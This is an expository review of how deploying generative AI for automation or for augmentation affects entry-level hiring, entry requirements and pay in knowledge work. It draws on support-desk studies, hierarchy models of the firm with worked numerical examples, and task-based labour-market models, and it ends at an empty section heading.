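# Automation versus augmentation: how the way generative AI is deployed affects who gets knowledge work

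## Automation, augmentation and participation in knowledge work

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other content on request. Firms now use it in much of knowledge work, meaning jobs that consist mainly of applying knowledge, such as customer support, programming, accountancy and consulting. A firm can use it for automation, where the AI carries out a task and a person at most checks the result, or for augmentation, where a person carries out the task with the AI's help. Economists sorted earlier technologies in roughly this way, but generative AI gives firms an unusually open choice because the same model can often do either.

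Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that how firms deploy AI matters more for jobs than how fast it spreads, which is the focus of much of the debate. If they are right, two countries with equally widespread AI could have very different numbers of entry-level jobs because their firms made different decisions about how to use it. Testing that idea requires clear definitions, because people who write about AI and work often treat several different quantities as one.

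### One support desk, two modes

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tried both automation and augmentation at the same customer-support desk, which serves its online marketplace, Taobao. In 2024 the desk had about 38,000 workers, who answered customers by text chat about refunds, exchanges and late parcels.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied the augmented version, an assistant that Alibaba built in 2023. It diagnoses a customer's problem and proposes a solution, and shows both to the support worker as draft messages. The worker conducts the chat and can send, rewrite or ignore the drafts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied the automated version, which Alibaba developed in May 2024. The AI talks to the customer directly and tries to resolve the problem by itself. A support worker supervises,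 and takes over when monitoring software flags a chat as at risk or when the worker expects a problem.

During the August 2024 trial, the AI at the automated desk worked alone only on standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. The workers who supervised it handled all the other chats themselves, so Alibaba had automated only one task within the support worker's job. Salesforce, a maker of business software, reports a larger share, with its AI now resolving 63% of customer questions on its own help site. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since Taobao already had an older, rule-based chatbot that screened enquiries and passed on only those it could not resolve.

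"Every job is a bundle of tasks", as Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, put it. A radiologist reads X-rays, but also talks to patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff. Most research on AI and work takes its tasks from a US Department of Labor database, where a task is a unit of work specific to one occupation, and a mode applies to a unit of that size. Bank tellers are the usual historical example. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) recounts how cash machines took over the dispensing of cash in the 1970s and 1980s while tellers moved on to explaining financial services, and how the number of tellers grew as banks opened more branches. (Online banking later reduced it.)

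The same tool can be used for either augmentation or automation. A coding assistant augments a programmer when it completes lines as they type, and automates the work when it writes a whole module for the programmer to review. For this reason, Xu and colleagues place GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, in both modes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* distinguishes two generations of coding tools, those that assist developers and those to which developers delegate. Other economists speak of "co-pilots" and "co-workers". All of these distinctions depend on who carries out the task.

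Some critics doubt that the distinction between automation and augmentation is useful. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) dismisses it as "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and poorly supported by economic history. On this view, the operator of an industrial machine looks augmented only if one overlooks the workers the machine displaced.

A hypothetical support desk illustrates the objection. Suppose 100 workers answer 5,000 chats a day. If suggested replies let each worker answer 25% more chats, 80 workers can do the same work. If the AI instead answers a tenth of the chats itself, the desk still needs 90 workers, plus some time for supervision. Augmentation therefore cuts more jobs than automation in this example, unless cheaper or better support brings in more chats. This seems a good reason not to assume that augmentation preserves jobs. It is a weaker reason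 to drop the distinction between augmentation and automation, which describes how people and software share a task rather than how many jobs remain.

### Exposure, adoption rate and deployment mode

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. About 19% of US workers were in jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed. They deliberately defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so answering a refund enquiry gets the same score whether the AI drafts the reply for a person or sends it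 itself.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out other limits in *AI Exposure Scores*. They note that the scores reflect what a model of early 2023 could do, and that a list of separate tasks leaves out the judgement and relationships that hold a job together. They also cite a replication in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on which of three newer models applied the 2023 rubric.

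The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that use generative AI at all, whatever the mode. Published figures vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI of any kind, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI. Part of the gap arises because some figures count firms and others count workers. Most firms are tiny, but large firms employ most people and adopt AI at higher rates. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, calculates the rate both ways from a single survey, and it rises only from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most of the gap between 18% and 78% must therefore have other causes, probably the wording of the questions and the choice of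 executives as respondents.

Survey wording alone can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau in September 2025 that they used AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was about 30%. The wording then stayed the same while the figure rose to 40.7% in early October 2026, so that increase looks like real growth. On October 19 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

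Exposure is also a poor guide to adoption. *Beyond Exposure* compares exposure scores with a representative survey of German employees and finds that exposure accounts for 14% of the differences between occupations in how much workers use AI. An index that also includes the cost of the AI and the worker's productivity relative to pay accounts for 60%. Firms adopt AI where it is profitable, which is often not where the technology could do the most.

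Measures of exposure and adoption don't show how AI is deployed. When Alibaba followed its 2023 assistant with an AI that answers customers itself, support workers spent their day differently, but the exposure of their work did not change, and any survey would have counted Alibaba as an adopter both times.

### What participation in knowledge work means

Participation in knowledge work refers to who gets and keeps jobs that consist mainly of applying knowledge. Its three measures are headcount, the hiring of beginners, and the entry requirement, which is the least knowledge a firm requires of the junior workers it hires. Economists say a job is upskilled when its entry requirement rises and deskilled when it falls. In this sense, both terms describe the job, not whether a particular worker gains or loses ability.

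Headcount can hold steady while hiring of beginners collapses, because a firm that stops recruiting juniors but keeps its experienced staff shrinks slowly at first. Xu and colleagues cite payroll research that found a similar pattern. Since 2022, early-career employment has fallen in the US occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment has held up or risen. Total employment alone would not show most of this change.

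Employment and entry requirements often move in opposite directions, and Autor and Thompson explain why using two kinds of clerk. Computers took over routine work from both. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic but kept complex reconciliation and problem-solving, so fewer people now qualify for the job. Their employment fell by 32% and their wages rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training but kept counting and stocking, so many more people now qualify. Their employment grew by 175% and their wages fell by 13%. Online retail also created a lot of warehouse work, so the inventory clerks' figures don't isolate the effect of automation. But Autor and Thompson find the same general pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018.

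In both cases the two measures agree about access, with accounting becoming harder to enter and inventory work easier. Generative AI can also make them disagree. A support desk that gives its workers suggested replies may be able to hire people who know less about the products, which widens access, but it may also need fewer workers because each one answers more chats, which narrows it. Whether augmentation widens participation at such a desk therefore depends on which measure is used. Wages are a separate matter, since a job can open up to more people while its pay falls.

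The clerks also pose a problem for any theory based on the distinction between automation and augmentation, because both occupations were automated, with opposite results. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to whether the machine took over the expert tasks or the simple ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a related argument by Agrawal and colleagues, that satellite navigation lowered the barrier to driving for a ride-hailing service. Automation at a support desk can raise the entry requirement if the AI answers easy refund questions and leaves unusual cases to people, or lower it if the AI diagnoses the fault and leaves a person to reassure the customer.

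### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their paper's introduction than in its abstract. In the introduction, they write that the consequences of generative AI for the labour market "depend less on the overall rate of adoption" than on how firms deploy it within their hierarchies, which means that deployment matters more than adoption. In the abstract, they write that the consequences depend on deployment design "rather than adoption intensity alone", which means only that deployment matters as well. By deployment they mean both whether the AI automates or augments work and whether junior workers or senior experts use it. They base their argument on a mathematical model of a firm with juniors and experts. In the model, automating the juniors' tasks leads the firm to hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, while augmenting them leaves their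 number unchanged and lowers the entry requirement.

The weak form of the claim requires only that the same amount of AI affect participation differently under automation than under augmentation. The strong form concerns the relative sizes of effects, and the model alone cannot establish it because it describes one firm at a time and contains no economy-wide adoption rate.

A simple calculation shows what the strong form needs. Let A be the share of firms that adopt generative AI and m the share of adopters that automate. Suppose that junior employment changes by a per cent at a firm that automates and by g per cent at one that augments, and ignore any effect on other firms. With firms of equal size, the average change is

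A × (m × a + (1 − m) × g).

In a hypothetical example, automation changes junior employment at adopting firms by a = −10% and augmentation changes it by g = +2%. If 40% of firms adopt AI and half of those automate, junior employment falls by 1.6% overall. Doubling adoption to 80% doubles the fall to 3.2%. If adoption stays at 40%, junior employment falls by 4% when every adopter automates and rises by 0.8% when every adopter augments. Mode therefore matters more than adoption here, and only a change of mode can turn the loss into a gain. The result is different if augmentation also reduces junior employment, with g = −8%. Junior employment then falls by 3.6% at the original adoption rate and mix of modes, and by 7.2% if adoption doubles, but moving all adopters to either mode changes the figure by only 0.4 percentage points. The strong claim that mode matters more than adoption is therefore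 plausible if the two modes have opposite, or at least very different, effects on participation. If both reduce it by similar amounts, the adoption rate matters more.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show how automation or augmentation could raise or lower the entry requirement for a job under given assumptions, but not how often firms choose either mode. Logs of what people ask an AI to do come closest to showing which mode they use, but they don't cover what happens outside the chat. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, notes that people may go on to edit an answer elsewhere, so some apparent automation is really augmentation. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) also cautions that one platform's users do not represent the whole economy. Experiments can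 isolate the effect of a mode because they assign access to AI at random. However, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, found that over 70% of experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, and an experiment on existing staff cannot show whom the firm would hire next. Payroll records and job advertisements do cover hiring, but they leave the causes uncertain. For example, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work in which advertisements for exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when interest rates were rising. Self-reports can capture plans and expectations that other sources miss, but the answers depend on who gives them. When Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%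 over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

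## Models of the firm: whom a firm hires under each mode

Support desks, law firms and software teams tend to divide work by difficulty. Juniors take whatever comes in and pass what they can't handle to someone more senior. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) gave the explanation that later models build on. Learning takes time and effort, and it is hard to know in advance who can solve a given problem. It is therefore efficient for ordinary workers to learn to solve the common problems, and for a few experts to learn to solve the rare ones and answer questions. Experts can then apply their knowledge to many people's problems instead of only their own.

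Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that this arrangement increases the production of law offices by at least 30%, compared with offices whose lawyers don't specialise in this way. It also widens pay gaps, raising the pay of a lawyer at the 95th percentile from 3.7 to 4.8 times that of the median lawyer. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, reached a similar conclusion in theory, and also found that people at the bottom of such a hierarchy learn relatively less than they would working alone.

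Generative AI can do the easy work or answer questions, or it can help the people who do either. Xu and colleagues model whom a firm hires in each case.

### The firm before AI

The firm in the model receives one problem per unit of time. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a person with knowledge x can solve any problem up to difficulty x. One junior attempts every problem. A junior with knowledge 0.4 solves 40% of them alone and takes the rest to an expert, who can solve any problem. Each question takes t_c units of an expert's time, so the firm needs (1 − x) × t_c experts for each junior. The firm solves every problem and earns 1 from each.

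A person with knowledge x earns w + ½kx². The w pays for their time and the rest pays for what they know, with k setting how expensive knowledge is. Because x is squared, each further step in knowledge costs more than the one before. An expert, with x = 1, earns w + ½k. The firm's profit is its income minus the pay of the junior and the experts:

1 − (w + ½kx²) − (w + ½k)(1 − x)t_c

A more knowledgeable junior costs more but asks fewer questions. Each small step up in x adds to the junior's pay at the rate kx and saves expert time worth (w + ½k)t_c, so the firm does best where the two are equal. That gives the entry requirement:

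x = (w + ½k)t_c / k

With illustrative values of k = 0.8, w = 0.25 and t_c = 0.5, an expert earns 0.65 and the entry requirement is 0.406. The firm employs about one expert for every 3.4 juniors. A junior earns 0.316, about half of an expert's pay.

### Automating the juniors' tasks

Suppose that the firm now automates the easy problems. The AI handles everything up to difficulty r, which measures its capability, and gets a fraction h of those problems wrong. Wrong answers look as convincing as right ones, so a junior checks every answer, which takes t_v units of time, and redoes the wrong ones, which takes t_r. The number of juniors the firm needs is no longer 1 but

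N = (1 − r) + (t_v + h × t_r) × r

and its profit becomes

1 − N(w + ½kx²) − (w + ½k)(1 − x)t_c

Suppose the AI's capability is 0.4 and its error rate is 0.1, with t_v = 0.3 and t_r = 0.8. The problems the AI doesn't attempt require 0.6 of a junior. Checking the AI's answers adds 0.12 and redoing the wrong ones adds 0.032, so the firm needs 0.752 juniors.

The AI does nothing for the experts in this case. It solves the easy problems, which juniors never asked about anyway, while a problem of difficulty 0.7 still goes to an expert unless the junior knows enough to solve it. A more knowledgeable junior therefore saves as much expert time as before. But the firm has fewer juniors to pay for that knowledge, so it is willing to buy more of it. The entry requirement rises to

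x = (w + ½k)t_c / (kN)

which is 0.406 divided by 0.752, or 0.540. Juniors now earn 0.367. They ask fewer questions, so the firm also needs fewer experts, 0.230 instead of 0.297.

Automation can also raise the entry requirement because juniors can't check answers to problems that are too hard for them to solve. Their knowledge therefore has to be at least as great as the AI's capability. In the example, this floor is 0.4 and has no effect because the firm already wants juniors with knowledge of 0.540. The floor starts to matter when the AI is capable but unreliable. If the error rate were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the floor would set the entry requirement once capability passed about 0.60.

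In Xu and colleagues' model, the requirement for recruits rises mainly because the firm has fewer juniors to pay. The need to verify the AI's work takes over only at high capability and fairly high error rates, so checking seems to matter less in their formula than in their explanation. Until the floor takes effect, time spent on checking keeps more juniors on the payroll, which makes knowledge more expensive and holds the requirement down. An AI that never erred and needed no checking would push the requirement up to 0.677. Xu and colleagues note the odd implication that a more accurate AI leads the firm to ask more of its recruits.

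### Augmenting the juniors

An assistant that works alongside the junior has a different effect. It extends the junior's reach from x to x + r(1 − x), so a junior with knowledge 0.358 and an AI of capability 0.4 can attempt problems up to difficulty 0.615. The gain is largest for people who know least. But juniors can't judge answers beyond their own knowledge, so an expert has to check those, and has to step in when the answer is wrong. On average, each problem beyond the junior's own knowledge now takes up

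c = r(t_v + h × t_c) + (1 − r)t_c

units of expert time. In the example that is 0.44, compared with 0.5 before AI. The junior still works on every problem, so the firm still employs one, and its profit is

1 − (w + ½kx²) − (w + ½k)(1 − x)c

The best entry requirement follows as before, with c in place of t_c:

x = (w + ½k)c / k

It falls to 0.358, because gaps in a junior's knowledge now cost the firm less. The firm employs 0.283 experts, slightly fewer than before.

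Both results come from one formula for the entry requirement, (w + ½k)c / (kN). Automating junior tasks raises the requirement by lowering N, the number of juniors whose knowledge the firm pays for. Augmenting juniors reduces the requirement by lowering c, the expert time each hard problem takes.

The firm would not hire a person with knowledge 0.38 before AI, but would if it augmented its juniors. A person with knowledge 0.45 would qualify before AI, but not if the firm automated. Although augmentation opens the junior job to more people, it lowers the pay to 0.301, about 5% less than before AI. Under automation the job pays 0.367, about 16% more than before AI, but the automated firm has a quarter fewer of these jobs.

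The sizes of these effects are not strictly comparable. At a capability of 0.4, the automating AI attempts 40% of all problems, while the assistant helps with 40% of the problems beyond the junior's knowledge, which is about 26% of all problems. This difference doesn't change the directions of the effects.

### Deploying AI at the level of the experts

Firms can also use AI to change how juniors get help. Xu and colleagues mention Lilli, a system at the consultancy McKinsey that answers questions junior staff would otherwise take to senior colleagues. In the model, this is automation at the level of the experts. The AI answers juniors' questions up to difficulty r, human experts check the resulting work, and harder questions still go to the experts directly. Profit is then

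1 − (w + ½kx²) − (w + ½k)[(1 − r)t_c + (r − x)(t_v + h × t_c)]

In the model, augmented experts use AI to find information and draft replies. This cuts the time per question from t_c to (1 − r + h)t_c, where h covers the cases in which the AI errs and the expert starts again.

Either way, help becomes cheaper and the number of juniors stays at one, so the entry requirement falls. The table gives the results for the same example.

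| Deployment | Entry requirement | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert | Junior pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.406 | 1 | 0.297 | 3.37 | 0.316 |
| Automation, junior level | 0.540 | 0.752 | 0.230 | 3.27 | 0.367 |
| Augmentation, junior level | 0.358 | 1 | 0.283 | 3.54 | 0.301 |
| Automation, expert level | 0.284 | 1 | 0.340 | 2.94 | 0.282 |
| Augmentation, expert level | 0.284 | 1 | 0.250 | 3.99 | 0.282 |

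Automation raises the entry requirement to 0.540 when the AI does the juniors' work and lowers it to 0.284 when the AI answers their questions. The second figure matches the one for expert-level augmentation only because of the values in the example. In the model, where the AI is deployed matters as much as the mode, which makes the theory harder to test. For example, a record that an AI fully answered a legal question doesn't show whether it replaced a junior lawyer's work or a conversation with a partner.

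Once a firm adopts expert-level automation, its entry requirement no longer depends on how capable the AI is. Hiring a slightly less knowledgeable junior sends a few more easy questions to the AI, and each takes the same time to check however many hard questions the AI can also answer. In the example, the firm doesn't adopt the AI if its capability is below about 0.345, because it would answer too few of the juniors' questions to be worth having. Adoption at first raises the number of experts, from 0.297 to 0.340 in the example, because the less knowledgeable juniors ask more questions and an expert has to check every piece of work that the AI guided.

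Xu and colleagues treat both mode and location as given, since law, liability and old software may limit a firm's choice. But their model can also be used to compare what each deployment would earn a firm that could choose freely. Leaving aside the price of the AI, profit per problem in the example rises from 0.491 to 0.575 with junior-level automation, 0.555 with expert-level augmentation and 0.515 with junior-level augmentation. The deployment that shuts out the most beginners is also the most profitable here, though that depends on the values chosen.

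### The number of juniors per expert

Xu and colleagues find that as AI improves, the span of control, the number of juniors per expert, first falls and then rises. With junior-level automation in the example, it falls from 3.37 to 3.25 as the AI's capability reaches about 0.30, returns to its original level at about 0.51, and passes 5 at 0.8. At first the firm mostly cuts juniors. Later the entry requirement rises faster and faster, juniors ask few questions, and the number of experts falls more quickly than the number of juniors.

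If the AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the hierarchy disappears. In the example this happens at a capability of about 0.96, when the entry requirement reaches 1, so everyone left knows as much as an expert and the firm has no job for a beginner. The firm then employs 0.406 people, down from 1.297, and pays each of them an expert's wage. If the AI's error rate were above about 0.13, the hierarchy would survive at any capability, because checking and redoing the AI's work would occupy too many juniors. Augmentation never removes the experts in this model, since someone has to check the work that juniors can't judge.

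Xu and colleagues describe the U shape as common to all four deployments, but in their formulas only expert-level automation always lowers the span at first, at the moment of adoption. Junior-level automation does so only if the firm's entry requirement, x, was below ½ before AI, and augmentation at either level does so only if x was above ½. The number of experts under augmentation is proportional to x(1 − x), which is greatest at x = ½, so lowering the requirement from 0.8 to 0.6 increases the need for experts, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces it. A firm that starts at 0.406 can therefore follow the U under junior-level automation, but its span rises from the outset if it augments.

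Xu and colleagues offer the model as an explanation for payroll data on occupations exposed to AI. In the latest count, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations is 19% below where it would otherwise be, with no comparable gap for experienced staff. The model fits the drop among young workers better than the lack of one among experienced staff. In the example, junior-level automation cuts the number of juniors by 25% and the number of experts by 23%. Experts always lose some work because better-qualified juniors ask them for less help. Their losses are small relative to juniors' losses only where the entry requirement was low to begin with. At a firm that started at 0.1, the first steps of automation would cut expert jobs by a ninth of the percentage by which they cut junior jobs, compared with about two thirds at a firm that started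 at 0.406.

### Autonomous AI and co-pilots when wages can change

Xu and colleagues study one firm that takes the pay for each level of knowledge as given. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, also start from Garicano's hierarchy, but they model a whole economy in which firms compete for people and wages adjust. Each person has a fixed level of knowledge between 0 and 1. People either work on problems, alone or with someone to ask, or become "solvers" who help others. There can be any number of AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do everything a person with that knowledge can, including working on problems alone. Non-autonomous agents can only give advice, as co-pilots. Firms can get nearly all the computing power they might want, and people's time is the scarce resource.

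The distinction between autonomous agents and co-pilots is close to the one between automation and augmentation, though a co-pilot that answers questions in place of a human solver also resembles Xu and colleagues' expert-level automation. Ide and Talamàs find that co-pilots favour the people who know least and autonomous agents favour those who know most, while total output is higher with autonomous agents. Output is higher because an autonomous agent can work on a problem of its own, whereas one that can only advise goes unused when nobody needs advice.

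Idle capacity also explains much of the effect on pay. An autonomous agent can always work alone, so a firm that wants its advice has to pay for what it would otherwise produce. Co-pilots cannot work alone, and because some are always idle, their price falls to zero. Competition between firms then passes the whole benefit to the workers they advise. The most knowledgeable people, by contrast, earn more with autonomous agents, which do routine work for them to supervise, while co-pilots may compete with them as advisers.

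Pay for the least knowledgeable person also depends on how capable the AI is. Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as someone who did routine work before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. In their illustrations, knowledge spreads evenly from 0 to 1 and each request for help takes half a unit of a solver's time. Solving the model with those values gives the following pay for the person with the least knowledge:

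| | Basic AI (knowledge 0.425) | Advanced AI (knowledge 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autonomous AI | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Co-pilot only | 0.43 | 0.85 |

The person with the most knowledge earns 1.58 before AI and 2.00 with autonomous AI of either kind. People in the middle fare worst under autonomous AI. Anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, so the most knowledgeable person would lose too if the AI matched them.

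The fall from 0.36 to 0.27 happens at firms that don't use AI. Basic autonomous agents draw the best solvers away to supervise them, and people who had done routine work move up to fill the gap. Those who remain in routine work then get help from less knowledgeable people, so they solve fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs point to a study of investment banks in which junior analysts became more separated from senior partners as AI took over tasks they had once shared, though they call the evidence anecdotal. If this effect is real, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't will understate the harm, because workers at the firms without AI are also worse off.

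Both models find that an AI which only advises is good for people with little knowledge, but they differ on automation and pay. In Xu and colleagues' model, junior-level automation raises the entry requirement however capable the AI is, while Ide and Talamàs find that a sufficiently advanced autonomous AI also helps the least knowledgeable people. Under augmentation, junior jobs pay less in Xu and colleagues' model, while the least knowledgeable people earn more in Ide and Talamàs's. This difference in pay is smaller than it looks, because Xu and colleagues tie each person's pay to what they know. The junior job pays less because the firm now gives it to someone who knows less. The firm keeps the savings, whereas in Ide and Talamàs's model competition between firms would pass them on to workers.

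Neither model measures how many people have jobs, which is what most of the public debate is about. Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more problems than people and AI agents can handle, so everyone works and only roles and pay change. When they drop this assumption and there is enough computing power for the problems to run out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### What the results depend on

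Xu and colleagues test several of their assumptions by letting error rates fall as AI capability rises, making the firm pay for better AI, and letting it hire experts who don't know everything. The main effects keep the same direction, except that when error rates fall with capability, the entry requirement under expert-level automation comes to depend on capability. Some of their other assumptions matter more.

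In the main model, augmentation lets juniors solve harder problems but doesn't make them faster at the ones they can already solve, so the firm needs one junior before and after. That augmentation preserves junior jobs is therefore an assumption rather than a result. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, where the assistant also speeds up work on problems that a junior already understands. If the speed-up is strong, augmentation raises the entry requirement, because a junior who knows more can work faster on more problems. In the extreme, the hierarchy collapses just as it does under automation.

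In the worked example, making juniors only about 10% more productive on problems within their own knowledge cancels the fall in the entry requirement, returning it to 0.406. At 25%, the requirement reaches 0.493 and the firm needs only 0.90 juniors. Xu and colleagues motivate their appendix with an experiment in which consultants with AI worked 25.1% faster. If juniors gained that much on familiar work, an augmented firm would hire fewer and more knowledgeable juniors, much like an automated one. This seems the most serious difficulty for the claim that mode decides who gets hired, since the outcome depends on whether the assistant mainly extends what beginners can do or mainly speeds up what they can already do.

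The main model also fixes the firm's output at one problem per unit of time, so a firm whose costs fall can't take on more work, and no deployment can increase the number of juniors.

The model's assumptions about errors affect the sizes of its predicted effects more than their directions. It assumes that the firm checks every AI answer and that the checker catches every mistake. Without any checking or errors, the entry requirement in the example would be 0.677 under junior-level automation and 0.244 under junior-level augmentation, compared with 0.540 and 0.358, so checking narrows the gap between the modes. Junior-level augmentation is worthwhile in the example only if the AI errs less than 40% of the time, because expensive experts do the checking, while junior-level automation is worthwhile up to an error rate of about 87%, because juniors do it. Few managers would hand work to a system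 that failed that often, which suggests that the model leaves out some of the cost of errors, such as the cost of mistakes that checkers miss. Xu and colleagues expect their predictions to hold best in software, law and financial analysis, where answers are right or wrong and mistakes are expensive, and less well in design or marketing.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody learns, so juniors never become experts and the firm hires whatever knowledge it needs from outside. In the limiting case, where every employee is fully expert, the firm trains no one and depends on other firms to train its experts. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens when people can acquire practical skill only by working alongside someone who has it. Beginners accept low pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings to pay for training,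 so they can offer only their labour. Entry-level automation makes that labour less valuable, so the best experts take on fewer beginners. The beginners they turn away work for less skilled experts and learn less.

Output rises as soon as firms automate, but growth can slow afterwards, even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall. The effect on growth reverses if the AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where the affected beginners go. If that is right, the quality of juniors' training can decline even while their number and the entry requirement both look healthy.

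Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when a firm still profits from training a junior. Juniors traditionally do menial work in exchange for training, and AI now does more of that work. But AI may also make a fully trained person more valuable. Rayo described the outcome to Kellogg Insight (2026), a business school's magazine, as "a race between the two". The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. According to the paper, training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if that ratio is above Euler's number, about 2.72. Below it, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end such careers altogether.

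Timing also makes it hard to infer the mode from hiring. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms that promote from within. When AI makes each person more productive, these firms eventually return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors, but they freeze junior hiring in the meantime and may swing back and forth before settling. When AI makes people learn faster, the ratio falls permanently. A firm that only augmented its staff could therefore stop hiring beginners for a time, and its payroll would then look much like that of a firm that had automated beginners' work.

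## Models of the market: how many people are employed under each mode

Xu and colleagues fix their firm's output, so their model leaves out the firm's customers. A real firm whose costs fall can lower its price and sell more, and people who lose work in one place may find it in another. A model of employment across a whole market has to allow for both.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

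Most economists start from the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The economy in this model produces by carrying out a great many tasks, and either a worker or a machine does each of them, whichever costs less. Total pay is then the product of two numbers:

total wages = value of output × labour's share of that value

Automation lowers labour's share of income because machines do tasks that workers used to do, which economists call the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do, which is the productivity effect. Suppose machines take over tasks that earned workers a tenth of all wages. If the relative prices of tasks stay the same, output has to grow by 11% to keep total wages where they were. If it grows by only 5%, total wages fall by 5.5%.

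The size of the displacement effect depends little on how good the machine is. A firm hands over the whole task whether the machine is 2% or 60% cheaper than the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that barely beat the worker "so-so" technologies. These machines displace as much labor as much better ones would, but the economy gains very little from them.

New tasks have the opposite effect because they add to the work people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation until 2017 (cited in Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that labour's share of income in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016. They regard new tasks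 as the main reason two centuries of automation have not pushed labour's share towards zero.

In this model, augmentation makes workers faster at the tasks they keep. Because no tasks move from people to machines, labour's share of income stays roughly the same. Whether augmentation adds or removes jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

### Five kinds of technology

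Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson divide technologies more finely than automation and augmentation do. Most of their examples come from the work of electricians.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
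| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need specially trained installers | Up | Up |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which once took a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down |

In their view, only task-creating technology is unambiguously good for workers. A better cable stripper lets electricians work faster, but that also makes cabling cheaper, and they earn less if its price falls by more than the volume of work rises. An expertise-levelling tool opens a job to newcomers, who then compete with the people already in it.

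Most of what firms call augmentation is of kinds with uncertain effects. Alibaba's assistant for support workers is labour-augmenting because it speeds up chats they would have handled anyway, and expertise-levelling because it gives beginners answers that used to require experience. A firm can therefore choose augmentation over automation and still leave its workers worse off.

Acemoglu and colleagues also imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who need federal certification in the United States and earn a median of $79,000. The first tool directs an untrained person through each repair. The second suggests tests to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts. The first tool makes a mechanic's training worthless, so Acemoglu and colleagues class it as automation, even though a person still does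 the repair and an observer might call it augmentation.

They also distinguish new work, which requires scarce expertise, from more work of a familiar kind. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs that nearly anyone could do. Data scientists had no official job title in US statistics until 2018, but by 2024 there were 246,000 of them, with median pay of $113,000. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work offsets automation partly because the expertise it requires earns a premium.

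That premium makes new work good for labour as a whole, but it doesn't help a beginner who lacks the expertise. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same parts of the economy as existing jobs, including factories and offices. After 1980, automation removed many production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require far more education. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes "unambiguously" harder to defend when the question is who can enter the new work.

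### When both modes have the same effect

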